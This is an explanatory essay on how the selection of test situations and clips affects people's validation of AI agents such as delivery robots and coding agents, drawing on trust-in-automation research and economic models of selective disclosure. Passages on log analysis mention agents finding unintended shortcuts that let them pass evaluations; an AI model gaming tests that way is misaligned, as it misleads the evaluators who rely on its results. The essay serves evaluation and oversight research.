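# Who chooses the test states when people validate an agent by watching it

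## Judging an agent by watching a few situations

People often decide whether to trust an AI agent by watching it act. An agent is a physical or software system that chooses actions to carry out a task, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that writes code. A buyer might watch a demonstration video, a city official might watch a robot cross a junction, and a safety researcher might read the log of what a language model did with someone's files. Each of them sees the agent in a few situations and draws a conclusion about how it will act in the rest. That conclusion depends a good deal on who chose the situations and how.

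Some research on this problem comes from robotics and the psychology of automation, where researchers have studied for decades when operators rely on machines too much or too little. Other research comes from much newer work on testing language-model agents.

### One robot, three reels

Suppose a company makes a delivery robot that fails only at one rare kind of crossing, where it rolls out against the red light half the time. That kind of crossing accounts for one in 1,000 of the situations the robot meets, so the robot fails in one situation in 2,000. The company keeps 100,000 short clips of the robot at work, each covering a single situation. About 100 of them show the rare crossing, and the robot fails in about 50 of those.

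Three people each make a reel of twenty clips of the robot. Someone in marketing picks the best twenty, and the viewer sees the robot steer around prams and dogs and concludes that it is ready for the street. A statistician draws twenty at random. The chance that none of them shows the rare crossing is 0.999 to the power of 20, or about 98%, and the chance that none shows a failure is about 99%, so this reel will almost always look as clean as the marketing one. Its viewer also approves of the robot, with somewhat better reason, because a random sample gives information about the robot's average performance and a hand-picked one may not. A city inspector picks twenty clips of the rare crossing, and the viewer of that reel sees the robot run about ten red lights and wants it removed.

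All sixty clips are genuine, and the viewers disagree only because three people picked different ones. No single reel is enough to decide whether the robot should deliver groceries, because that depends on where it will work. It is a very good robot on a campus with no crossings of the bad kind, but in a town where every delivery round passes through one, it runs a red light on every other round.

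A large fleet also meets rare situations often. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company has more than 3,000 robots, which make over 125,000 road crossings a day without active human supervision. If one crossing in a thousand were the bad kind and these robots had the invented robot's flaw, they would meet that kind 125 times a day and fail about 62 times.

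Starship had a real accident of roughly this type in Tallinn on the evening of 26 October 2026, when one of its robots entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. According to The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents that relies here on press reports, a city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The transport company counted up to nine injured. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left before the police arrived; Starship answered that its telemetry showed the robot waiting for several minutes at a safe spot beside the road. Starship blamed a combination of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, quoted its head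 of operations as saying, "Exceptional situations do occur." One crash is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and Starship counts some 200 million crossings in its history. But a person could have watched a great many ordinary crossings in Tallinn without seeing that combination of lights.

### The terms

A state is the situation an agent is in when it acts, and a policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it picks an action in each state. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. At the bad crossing, the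 invented robot's policy might give waiting and rolling out a probability of one half each. Or the robot might roll out whenever the sun is low, and appear to do so "half the time" only because the description of the state leaves out the sun.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions the agent took in them. For a language-model agent, it is the transcript. A policy summary is a short set of clips or states meant to convey how an agent behaves in general. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses Amir and Amir's definition of a summary as a set of k trajectories, each containing l consecutive state-action pairs. Both numbers matter to a viewer. If l is small, for example, a clip of a crossing may end before the bus arrives.

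The pool is the N trajectories available to whoever chooses, and the sample is the K trajectories that viewers see. The selection rule is the procedure for choosing the sample from the pool. In the example, N is 100,000, K is 20, and the three rules are "the best twenty", "twenty at random" and "twenty from the rare crossing". A test state is a state that somebody picks for people to watch.

The viewers are using their reels for validation, which engineers distinguish from verification. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) follows the software-engineering standard of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. Verification means checking whether the behaviour matches its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether the product will "operate in and only in the ways that I want it to". Some fields draw the distinction differently or doubt that it exists,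 but it is fairly clear for the robot. An engineer can verify that the robot stops within 30 centimetres of a kerb, yet it may still stop where it blocks a wheelchair ramp, which nobody wanted and no requirement mentioned. *STL* also quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than errors in carrying them out. If so, safety depends heavily on validation, which needs a person's judgement of what they want.

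Validation should lead people to trust an agent as much as its abilities warrant. The usual account of trust comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by two industrial engineers, Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. The viewer of the marketing reel who sends the robot into a town full of bad crossings makes the same mistake. Disuse is rejecting automation that works, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers, and as the viewer of the inspector's reel does by banning the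 robot from a campus with no bad crossings.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how well differences in trust reflect differences in capability, and specificity is how far trust is tied to particular functions or moments instead of the whole system. Trust in the delivery robot can be calibrated overall but lack specificity. Someone who believes the robot succeeds 99.95% of the time is right on average but off by about 50 percentage points at the one place where it matters. So trust has to be calibrated in particular states as well as overall.

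Lee and See also say trust can rest on three kinds of information: what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). Clips show performance directly, but a viewer has to infer process and purpose. Lee and See cite work on trust between people which found that trust with only one basis was volatile. Trust based only on clips may be fragile in the same way.

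### Why somebody has to select

Huang and colleagues start from the difficulty that nobody can examine what a robot would do in every possible state. Watching one day of Starship's crossings, at ten seconds each, would take about 350 hours, a full shift for some 43 people. That is expensive but possible, but it would cover only the crossings that happened that day. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as rain, glare, a parked van or a lit advertisement, are enough to describe more than a million different crossings, most of which no robot has encountered.

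Reading an agent's transcripts takes even longer than watching it act. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide to studying transcripts of language-model agents, says that reading all of a large set is impractical and recommends sampling. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for long agent runs, argues that evaluations reveal less about an agent as they get longer, more complex and more parallel.

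People can judge an agent without watching it, but the alternatives do not remove the need to watch. One alternative is to rely on a summary statistic. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who learns that a self-driving car has gone more than a million miles without causing an accident. The passenger is reassured but still doesn't know which situations the car cannot handle, and so doesn't know when to take the wheel. Another alternative is to read the agent's rules, if it has them in a readable form. Hurley and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, people who had to validate behaviour from formal logical specifications got fewer than half of their answers right, and experts in such logic did only slightly better than novices.

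People watch some of what the agent does and take the rest on trust. Lee and See describe trust as replacing supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, so the behavior people do observe is unusually important.

### Who can choose

Six kinds of chooser come up in practice. They differ in what they know about the agent and in what they stand to gain.

| Chooser | Knowledge | Interest | Likely reel of the delivery robot |
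|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most: training, logs, past failures | A sale or an approval, but also no scandal afterwards | Ordinary pavements |
| Red team (people or programs with the job of finding failures) | Skill at breaking systems; access varies | Finding a failure | The rare crossing, if they discover it |
| Algorithm | Whatever it can compute from the policy or the logs | None of its own; its author sets the objective | Depends on the score it maximises |
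| Outside assessor | Experience with other agents; whatever access the developer grants | A name for independence, perhaps also the next contract | A standard set of crossings |
| Viewer | Their own streets and needs, little of the robot's workings | A right decision for their own use | The junction outside their house |
| Chance | None | None | Ordinary pavements, 98 times in 100 |

The people who know where an agent fails tend not to be the ones with an incentive to show it. The developer could find the 100 clips of the rare crossing in an afternoon but has the most to lose by showing them, while the resident who would most like to see them doesn't know they exist. A red team has no reason to hide the robot's failures, but showing only the failures it finds can also mislead. A viewer who thinks twenty failures are typical will reject a robot that works nearly everywhere.

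When an algorithm chooses the test states, its author has still decided what counts as worth showing, and often also how the viewer will reason. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) compares two assumptions about that reasoning. A viewer might infer the goal that would explain the agent's actions, or might simply expect the agent to repeat in similar states what it did in the ones shown. After seeing the delivery robot wait at a few kerbs, someone who infers goals may conclude that it gives safety a high priority and will wait everywhere, including at the bad crossing. Someone who reasons by similarity will expect it to wait only at kerbs like those. The paper found that a summary conveyed the policy better when the program that selected the states assumed the same way of reasoning as the program that reconstructed the policy from them. The viewers were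 computational models, so the result shows that the assumption matters but not which one fits real people.

Chance has no interest in the outcome and cannot be accused of flattery. But somebody has to decide what it draws from.

### Running, showing and ordering

More than one person usually chooses the clips, because the choice involves three decisions: which states the agent runs in, which of the resulting runs people see, and in what order. For the delivery robot, the engineers who plan the test routes might make the first decision, a video editor the second, and whoever lays out the web page the third, possibly without noticing that it is a decision.

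The choice of which situations to run limits what any later review can find. If the engineers test the robot only in a quiet suburb that has none of the crossings where it fails, a regulator can watch a random sample of the clips, or every clip in the archive, and still never see a failure, because no clip shows such a crossing.

Evaluators who choose good tests still need to look at what the agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This is its reply to the objection that a properly built test will give the right score without anyone reading the transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of language-model agents, supports the argument. Its researchers discovered a flaw in one agent's scaffold, the software around the model, only through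 automated analysis of the logs after they had finished evaluating the agent.

That project also divides the work in an increasingly common way. The researchers choose what the agents are tested on. Docent, a program that uses language models to look for particular behaviours, flags some of the logs. People then read a sample of the flagged logs to check the program's precision, or how often its flags are correct. This check can catch false alarms but not failures that Docent missed, because people read only flagged logs.

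Whoever chooses which runs to show also chooses which parts of them to show. *Seven simple steps* suggests reading some transcripts only at the beginning and end, or reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. It also lists the kinds of runs that tend to contain problems: those that hit an error or came close to a limit, and those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut. These rules are sensible for finding problems, but a reader who forgot that the transcripts were selected this way would form a poor opinion of the agent.

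Order gets the least attention of the three. In Lee and See's account, a person's current trust builds on what the other party did before, and early impressions affect how people interpret later information. Much of the evidence they cite concerns trust between people, but it gives some reason to expect that the inspector's twenty clips would leave a different impression if the ten failures came first than if they came last.

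## What a selected sample can and cannot prove

The statistician's reel of the delivery robot is the easiest of the three to interpret, because chance picked the clips. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability q in each run, independently of its other runs. The probability of exactly s successes in n runs is

C(n, s) × q^s × (1 − q)^(n − s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s runs out of n. A viewer who knows s but not q can read the same formula as a likelihood. It then gives the probability of the observed result under each possible value of q.

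Often the sample contains no failures at all. An agent that fails with probability p gets through n runs cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes n independent test runs without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). An agent with a higher failure rate would complete all n runs without failing less than 5% of the time. For large n the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten clean runs give a bound of 26%, and 300 give a bound of 1%.

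The statistician's twenty clean clips give a bound of 14%, so they rule out only robots that fail more than about one time in seven. It would take nearly 6,000 clean clips to lower the bound to one in 2,000, the invented robot's true failure rate, and this robot would have only a 5% chance of producing them. A large sample is still useful if it contains one failure. In 300 runs, one failure raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

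Strictly, the 26% bound above does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 26%. That probability depends on a prior, meaning a view of how likely each failure rate was before the runs. A viewer who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would, after ten clean runs, be 95% sure that the rate is below 24%, which is close to the bound.

The size of the archive matters a great deal when somebody selects the clips, but hardly at all when they are drawn at random. Twenty random clips provide about as much evidence from an archive of 100,000 as from one of 1,000.

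### Three successes out of how many?

A company shows three clips of a robot successfully folding a shirt. Suppose the robot is either good and succeeds 90% of the time, or poor and succeeds 20% of the time, and the viewer initially thinks the two are equally likely.

If the company made only three attempts, a good robot would succeed in all three with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and a poor one with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. The likelihood ratio, the first number divided by the second, is about 91. A viewer who started with even odds should therefore be about 99% sure that the robot is good.

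Suppose the company made ten attempts and chose the best three. It can show three successes whenever at least three of the ten attempts succeed. In general, if each run succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of having K successes to show from N runs is the sum of C(N, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(N − j) over every j from K to N.

| Attempts behind the three clips | Chance of three successes to show, good robot | Same, poor robot | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the robot is good |
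|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.8% | 91 | 99% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 32.2% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 99.87% | 1.001 | 50% |

The viewer may see the same footage in all three cases. With 50 attempts, a poor robot will almost certainly succeed at least three times, so the clips provide almost no evidence of quality. The same is true of the delivery robot's marketing reel. Even a robot that failed 99.9% of the time would have about 100 successes in an archive of 100,000 clips, enough to fill a reel of twenty.

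A selected success still proves that the agent can succeed. If the viewer doubts that the robot can fold a shirt at all, the poor robot in the comparison is one that never succeeds, so a single genuine clip settles the question no matter how many attempts came before it.

### The worst of M runs

Suppose a red team makes M random runs of a robot and shows only the worst. A clip of a failure proves that the failure rate is above zero, but is little help in estimating the rate. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^M. A robot that fails one time in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, and one that fails one time in 2,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 2,000 runs, so a viewer who sees only the clip cannot tell these robots apart.

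If the searcher states M, the number of runs searched, the viewer can work out a lower bound on the agent's failure rate. An agent with a failure rate below 1 − 0.95^(1/M) would fail at least once in M runs less than 5% of the time. So a failure found in ten runs suggests a rate of at least 0.5%, while one found in 10,000 runs suggests only at least five in a million. These bounds are weak because the viewer doesn't know how many of the other runs failed. If the searcher also reports that number, the viewer can do the ordinary binomial calculation.

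A success can be more informative than a failure here. If the worst of 300 random runs is a success, all 300 succeeded, so a viewer who trusts the searcher's account of the selection can apply the 1% bound on the failure rate after watching one clip.

Most searchers look where they expect trouble instead of picking runs at random. Anyone who wants to estimate a frequency from their results therefore has to reweight each run by how often its situation comes up in ordinary use.

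### A viewer who expects the best clips

Economists also study cases where the viewer doesn't know the selection rule and has to infer it from the incentives of whoever selects the sample. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can check it in a product demonstration.

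If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when anything is withheld, the seller ends up revealing everything. Suppose a robot succeeded in eight of ten runs and its seller shows only the eight successes. The buyer knows two runs are missing and assumes they failed, so the seller gains nothing by hiding them.

This argument works only if there is room to show every run. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where there is room for only K of the N runs. In its model, a sender knows the true state θ (here, the agent's quality) and holds N signals (here, the agent's runs). The signals are independent given θ, and a better signal is relatively more likely when θ is higher. The sender can show up to K signals and cannot invent any. A receiver then chooses a number *a* and gets a payoff of −(*a* − θ)², so it wants *a* to be as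 close to θ as possible. The sender only wants *a* to be high. Both know N and K.

Their first proposition proves that the game has an equilibrium in which the sender shows the K best signals. The receiver expects this and assumes that no hidden signal is better than the worst one shown. Other equilibria exist, including an odd one in which the sender shows nothing because the receiver would take any evidence as a sign of low quality. Farina and colleagues rule these out by requiring the receiver to respond more favourably to better evidence.

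Their second proposition concerns informativeness, which they define as the correlation between θ and the receiver's choice a:

- With N fixed, informativeness rises as K rises.
- When the sender can show everything (K = N), it rises with N.
- With K fixed, it falls to zero as N grows without limit, though it may rise first.

The fall to zero happens because the model allows every signal to occur in every state, so with enough runs, even the worst agent will have K perfect runs to show.

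Farina and colleagues calculated informativeness for the version they used in the laboratory, where participants discounted selected evidence, but not enough. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. Each ball drawn from it has a grade from A to D, and 45% of the balls in a red urn are graded A, compared with 10% in a yellow one. If the sender shows one ball, predicted informativeness is 0.48 when only one was drawn, 0.45 when it is the best of ten, and 0.05 when it is the best of 50. If the sender shows three balls, it is 0.70 when only three were drawn, 0.85 when they are the best of ten, and 0.24 when they are the best of 50.

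### How selection can add information

The 0.85 is surprising because it means a rational receiver learns more from a self-serving choice of three balls out of ten than from three drawn at random. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a developer shows one attempt by a coding agent at a hard task. A good agent completes the task half the time, and a poor one does so one time in ten.

If the developer made only one attempt, a good agent is five times as likely as a poor one to produce a success. A failure is much weaker evidence. Good agents also fail half the time, so a poor agent is only 1.8 times as likely as a good one to fail.

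If the developer instead shows only the best of four attempts, a poor agent will have at least one success to show 34% of the time. A displayed success is then only 2.7 times as likely with a good agent as with a poor one, which Farina and colleagues call the imitation effect. A displayed failure now means that all four attempts failed, which is 10.5 times as likely with a poor agent as with a good one. Failures therefore appear less often but are stronger evidence when they do, which is the revelation effect.

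In this example, the revelation effect is stronger at first. Informativeness rises from 0.44 with one attempt to 0.62 with four, then falls to 0.46 with ten and 0.05 with 50. Being shown a failure after 50 attempts would be strong evidence that the agent is poor, but even a poor agent has at least one success to show 99.5% of the time.

The benefit depends on the viewer knowing that the clip is the best of four attempts. A viewer who thinks it is a single random attempt will give the success nearly twice the weight it deserves.

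### When the runs have scores

Sometimes viewers see a measurement, such as how far a robot jumped, instead of a success or failure. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare the highest scores from a larger set with the same number of randomly chosen scores. They find that the selected scores can be either more or less informative than the random ones, depending on the distribution of the data.

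Suppose the length of a jump is the robot's ability plus luck. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten jumps is on average 1.54 above the robot's ability, with a standard deviation of only 0.59. A viewer who knows it is the best of ten can subtract the 1.54 and get a more precise measurement than one random jump would give. If luck instead follows an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of 1, large flukes are more common. The best of ten then has a standard deviation of about 1.24, so it measures ability less precisely than one random jump.

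Whether selection helps or hurts the viewer depends on how the distribution of luck compares with the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe extremes such as the highest flood in a year. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, taking the best of N jumps adds a constant, log N, and leaves the spread unchanged, so the viewer can subtract the constant and learn as much as from an unselected jump. In a 2018 working version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition for a single observation. A larger N always helps if and only if log(−log F) is concave, where F is the cumulative distribution of luck, and always hurts if and only if it is convex. Roughly, selection helps when large strokes of good luck are rarer than under the Gumbel distribution and large strokes of bad luck are more common.

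If luck is normally distributed, a viewer could tell a good robot from a poor one from its best jump alone, provided it made enough attempts. Di Tillio and colleagues prove this in the 2017 version of their paper, but they call the convergence extremely slow. The best of 1,000 jumps still has a standard deviation about 0.35 times that of a single jump.

This is consistent with the result that informativeness falls to zero, because that result depends on there being a finite number of possible signals. A jump can always be a little longer, but a robot folding a shirt can do no better than succeed. Once a good robot and a poor one both have three successes, their makers have nothing better to show. So the more pessimistic result applies to clips that show only success or failure. Even where selection helps, the selected runs are only more informative than the same number of random runs. Seeing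 all the runs would be at least as informative.

In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) study clinical trials using a model with two possible outcomes. They distinguish choosing where to run a trial from choosing which results to report. Both kinds of selection hurt an evaluator who needs strong evidence before accepting a treatment. A more lenient evaluator, who rejects only on strongly negative evidence, can gain when the researcher chooses favourable places, because a bad result from a favourable place is especially convincing. Likewise, if a delivery robot runs a red light on a route its maker picked for a demonstration, the failure is especially strong evidence against the robot.

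Selection doesn't always harm viewers who don't realise that somebody chose the evidence. The 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* includes the case of an evaluator who is undecided between accepting and rejecting an agent, when the luck in each score is symmetric around its average. If this evaluator sees the better of two scores but takes it for a random one, the additional wrong acceptances exactly balance the wrong rejections avoided. If the luck is normally distributed, an unsuspecting evaluator who leans towards rejection can even gain, because the inflated score gets some of the many good agents they would otherwise turn down accepted.

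### When the viewer does not know N

A person watching a promotional clip usually doesn't know how many attempts came before it. Suppose the viewer of the three shirt-folding clips starts out thinking that 3, 10 and 50 attempts are equally likely. Three successes are evidence that the company made many attempts, so the viewer should raise the probability of 50 attempts from a third to about a half. The correct answer is therefore 67%, lower than the 75% simple average of the three answers in the table (99%, 76% and 50%).

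The clips prove even less if the company keeps filming until it has three successes. Both robots eventually produce three, so the clips do not distinguish between them at all. The number of attempts would distinguish them, because a good robot needs a little over three on average and a poor one needs fifteen.

Uncertainty about N generally hurts the viewer. Di Tillio and colleagues show in the 2018 version that when luck follows a Gumbel distribution, an evaluator who knows N loses nothing from selection, but one who is unsure of it does strictly worse, because the right amount to subtract depends on N. If luck is instead normally distributed and a score is equally likely to be a random one or the better of two, the evaluator still often does better than with a score known to be random, unless they already lean strongly towards acceptance. Farina and colleagues extend their model to a setting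 where only the sender knows N, and their main results still hold in the simple case of two states, two signals and one signal on display.

A sender can mislead a receiver who does not know N, even when there is room to show everything. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies a sender with a large dataset whose size the receiver does not know. The sender can drop unfavourable observations until the rest looks like a complete dataset from a better state. For example, a company with 1,000 runs, half of them successful, could delete 444 of the failures. The remaining 500 successes and 56 failures would look the same as the full record of an honest company whose agent succeeded in about 90% of 556 runs.

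This hurts the honest company, because the receiver has to be suspicious of its data too. In Gao's model, voluntary disclosure hurts senders with little data or a good state and helps senders with a lot of data and a poor state. The advantage disappears as the receiver's uncertainty about the amount of data does. A buyer who knew that the first company had made 1,000 runs would count the 444 missing runs as failures.

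### What a viewer could ask for

The obvious request is for N, the number of observations the developer selected from, and the developer may have reason to agree. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a "rat race" in which a researcher pays for extra observations to select from, but the evaluator expects this and discounts the result. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, the researcher gains nothing from the extra observations. Such a researcher would do better to prove how many observations they made, or to commit to making no extra ones.

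A viewer could also ask for more clips. In the model of Farina and colleagues, seeing more clips from the same number of attempts always helps a rational receiver. If the company had to show the best 15 of its 50 shirt-folding attempts instead of the best three, and all 15 succeeded, the likelihood ratio would be about 16 and the viewer could be 94% sure that the robot was good. Requiring the company to show a full three clips would achieve almost nothing, because with 50 attempts to choose from it would show three anyway.

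Farina and colleagues suggest compressing the evidence, as nutrition labels do, when viewers don't have time for more clips. For an agent, that could be a statement that it succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts. Someone then has to verify the statement, and the viewer no longer sees how the agent failed.

People validating an agent could also give each run its own slot in the display before anyone knows the result. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider two advocates who want to push a decision in opposite directions, as a developer and a red team might, and a receiver who takes a simple average of what they show. In their example, a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. If one side shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and both get equal space, the receiver arrives at 6.5. If instead each observation has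 its own slot, which stays empty when a side withholds that observation, the receiver sees one 9 for every four 4s in a large sample and arrives at 5. Neither side can use the space left by its unfavourable results to make its favourable ones more prominent.

Banning selection may backfire. Di Tillio and colleagues construct a case in which a researcher who is forbidden to select would rather produce no evidence, so the evaluator does better by allowing selection. A developer who could show only one random run might likewise cancel the demonstration.

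### How well the assumptions fit an agent

It is reasonable to assume that nobody can fake the evidence when a viewer watches the runs live or an outsider has checked their logs. The assumption is less safe for a video file. Farina and colleagues point out that verification takes resources, which is one reason a sender might be able to prove only K of N signals.

Their sender also knows the true state, whereas a developer may not know that the rare crossing exists. This difference doesn't matter much, because the sender's best strategy is to show the K best runs whatever the state, and someone who had seen only the runs could do the same.

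Independence is the assumption that fits worst. Both the binomial formula and the disclosure model treat runs as independent once the agent's quality is fixed, but runs that share a route, weather conditions or a software fault tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 300 clips come from 30 routes, ten from each, and the robot either always succeeds or always fails on a given route. The viewer then has 30 independent observations instead of 300, and seeing no failures gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

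A cherry-picked sample can be stronger evidence when the attempts are dependent. If all 50 attempts at folding a shirt must turn out the same way, the company can't pick out lucky successes. Three successes then count as one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5, which raises the viewer's confidence that the robot is good from 50% to 82%. If the attempts were independent, the same clips would leave that confidence at 50%. But the company could make the outcomes vary, and so be able to select successes again, by changing the shirt, the table or the lighting between attempts.

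## How viewers respond to selected evidence

A viewer who knows the selection rule can work out how much evidence a cherry-picked clip provides, but this takes arithmetic and some thought about the clips that were left out. Economists have tested whether people do this, mostly with coloured balls and numbers, because those tasks have a correct answer to compare with people's guesses. Robotics researchers have shown people clips of real robots and measured their trust, but have focused more on the content and order of the clips than on how viewers interpret the selection.

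### The best balls from the urn

Farina and colleagues had 414 students at Columbia University and New York University play their disclosure game with the red and yellow urns. The receiver stated how likely the urn was to be red, as a number from 0 to 1. A more accurate number gave the receiver a better chance of a prize, while a higher number earned the sender more. In each round, N balls were drawn and the sender could show up to K of them. K was either 1 or 3, and N was either K, 10 or 50, which made six versions of the game. Each student played one version in one role for 30 rounds, and everyone knew K and N. After each round, both players saw the urn's colour and all N balls. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, when the students had had time to learn.

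Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more balls to choose from. When the sender showed a ball with the top grade, A, and had drawn only that ball, receivers guessed 0.82 on average, which is almost exactly right. When the sender had picked it from 50 balls, the average guess fell to 0.64. If every sender showed their best ball out of 50, however, an A would be almost uninformative and the right guess would be about 0.50.

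Some senders did not show their best balls, so the receivers' trust was partly justified. In the game where senders showed three balls out of 50, about 17% of them showed high grades when the urn was red but often showed the worst ones when it was yellow. These senders earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who played selectively. Farina and colleagues call the lower-earning group "deception-averse" because the rules prevented senders from lying about a ball but let them mislead receivers with a truthfully reported one.

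Farina and colleagues compared receivers' guesses with the best possible guesses given what senders in each version actually did, holding the average grade of the displayed balls constant. When a sender chose three balls from 50 instead of having only three, receivers should have lowered their guesses by 43 points out of 100, but they lowered them by 28. When the sender chose three balls from ten, receivers should have lowered their guesses by 31 points but lowered them by 25. When senders could show only one ball, receivers lowered their guesses by 19 points instead of 29 if the sender chose from ten balls, and by 17 instead of 26 if the sender chose from 50. Receivers therefore made between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the necessary correction.

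Because of these errors, receivers lost most of the benefit that a rational receiver can get from selection. The correlation between the urn's colour and the best possible guess was 0.82 when senders chose from ten balls and 0.73 when they had only three. For receivers' actual guesses, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.59, which were not significantly different. When senders chose three balls from 50, the correlation was 0.39 for the best possible guess and 0.15 for receivers' guesses.

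Receivers also guessed too high when a sender showed nothing. In the games where N equalled K, their guesses after an empty message were 10 to 15 points too high, about the same error as with selected balls. Selection did more harm overall because it affected nearly every round, whereas senders in these games held back only about a third of their balls. Forcing them to show everything would not have helped much. When Farina and colleagues simulated this rule for the single-ball game, the correlation between colour and guess rose from 0.32 to at most 0.34. Although the rule stops senders from hiding bad balls, it also makes deception-averse senders show a misleadingly good ball they would have held back.

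Farina and colleagues could reproduce the pattern of errors with a model in which some receivers correct fully and others take what they see at face value. The average correction of two-thirds could therefore come from a mix of these two groups, without any individual correcting by two-thirds.

### Numbers that people forget are missing

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found a split of this kind among participants at the University of Bonn. They had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three. Everyone had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

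In one task, the first number was 150. A participant who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110, while the computer held back 50 and 90. The four visible numbers average 130. Someone who remembers that two numbers are missing, and that both must be below 100, can count each as 70 and get an average of 110. The median answer was 120 among the 74 people in this group and 110 in a control group of 38, who saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones. Both groups had the same information, but the first had to infer part of it from what was missing.

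Enke then estimated which rule each person followed over eight tasks. Only 53% of people were consistent enough to classify, but 87% of those either corrected perfectly or ignored the hidden numbers altogether. Hardly anyone consistently made half the correction. On average, the inconsistent people also leaned towards ignoring the hidden numbers, so their errors were not just random.

People might ignore hidden numbers because they can't work out how to correct for them, or because they never think about them. Three further experiments by Enke mainly support the second explanation. In one, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct. People should have counted each hidden number as 100, the average of all the possible values, but many again averaged only the visible ones. In another, every hidden number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy for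 everyone, but some people saw awkward numbers such as 104, 128 and 148 while others saw only 130s. The awkward numbers led to more neglect, even though people spent longer on them. In the third, an on-screen reminder of the numbers people did not see reduced neglect by about half.

A group of 75 people first completed six extra tasks with feedback, learning the true average after each pair, but then neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. Perhaps they could see from the true average that they were wrong, but not why. The students in the urn game saw the balls the sender had held back, and in many versions the receivers grew more sceptical during the session. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but it seems plausible that a buyer would learn more from seeing the discarded clips of a few past demonstrations than from hearing that the robots later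 disappointed.

### Telling people the selection rule

Most viewers of a demonstration know less than the participants in either experiment, because nobody has told them how the clips were chosen. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas tested how much that matters in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (2022). Each participant had an urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls with replacement. It showed the participant every red ball drawn, but each blue ball with only a 10% chance. After ten rounds with a 40-red urn, a typical participant would have seen about 20 red balls and 3 blue ones.

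Three groups of 62 students in Valencia did this task with different instructions. One group knew the exact rule. Another knew that the computer drew five balls and showed only some of them, but not which ones. The last group did not know that the computer was hiding anything. Since the three urns were equally likely, about a third of the guesses should have been "60 red".

| What participants knew | Guesses of "60 red" |
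|---|---|
| The exact selection rule | 31% |
| That they would see only some of the five balls | 53% |
| Nothing about selection | 57% |

The neglect disappeared when people were given the exact selection rule. The vague warning made almost no difference, although the people who received it knew how many balls the computer had drawn. They knew the equivalent of N for an agent, but not the selection rule. A viewer who asks a developer for the number of attempts should therefore also ask how the developer picked the clips.

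The vague warning did not make people more cautious either. Many of them saw samples that were almost entirely red and knew that no urn had more than 60 red balls, which should have made them suspicious. But confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups, and the misled groups were as confident as the one that knew the rule. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking applied the face-value rule more consistently when they didn't know the exact selection rule, so they were more likely to make inflated guesses.

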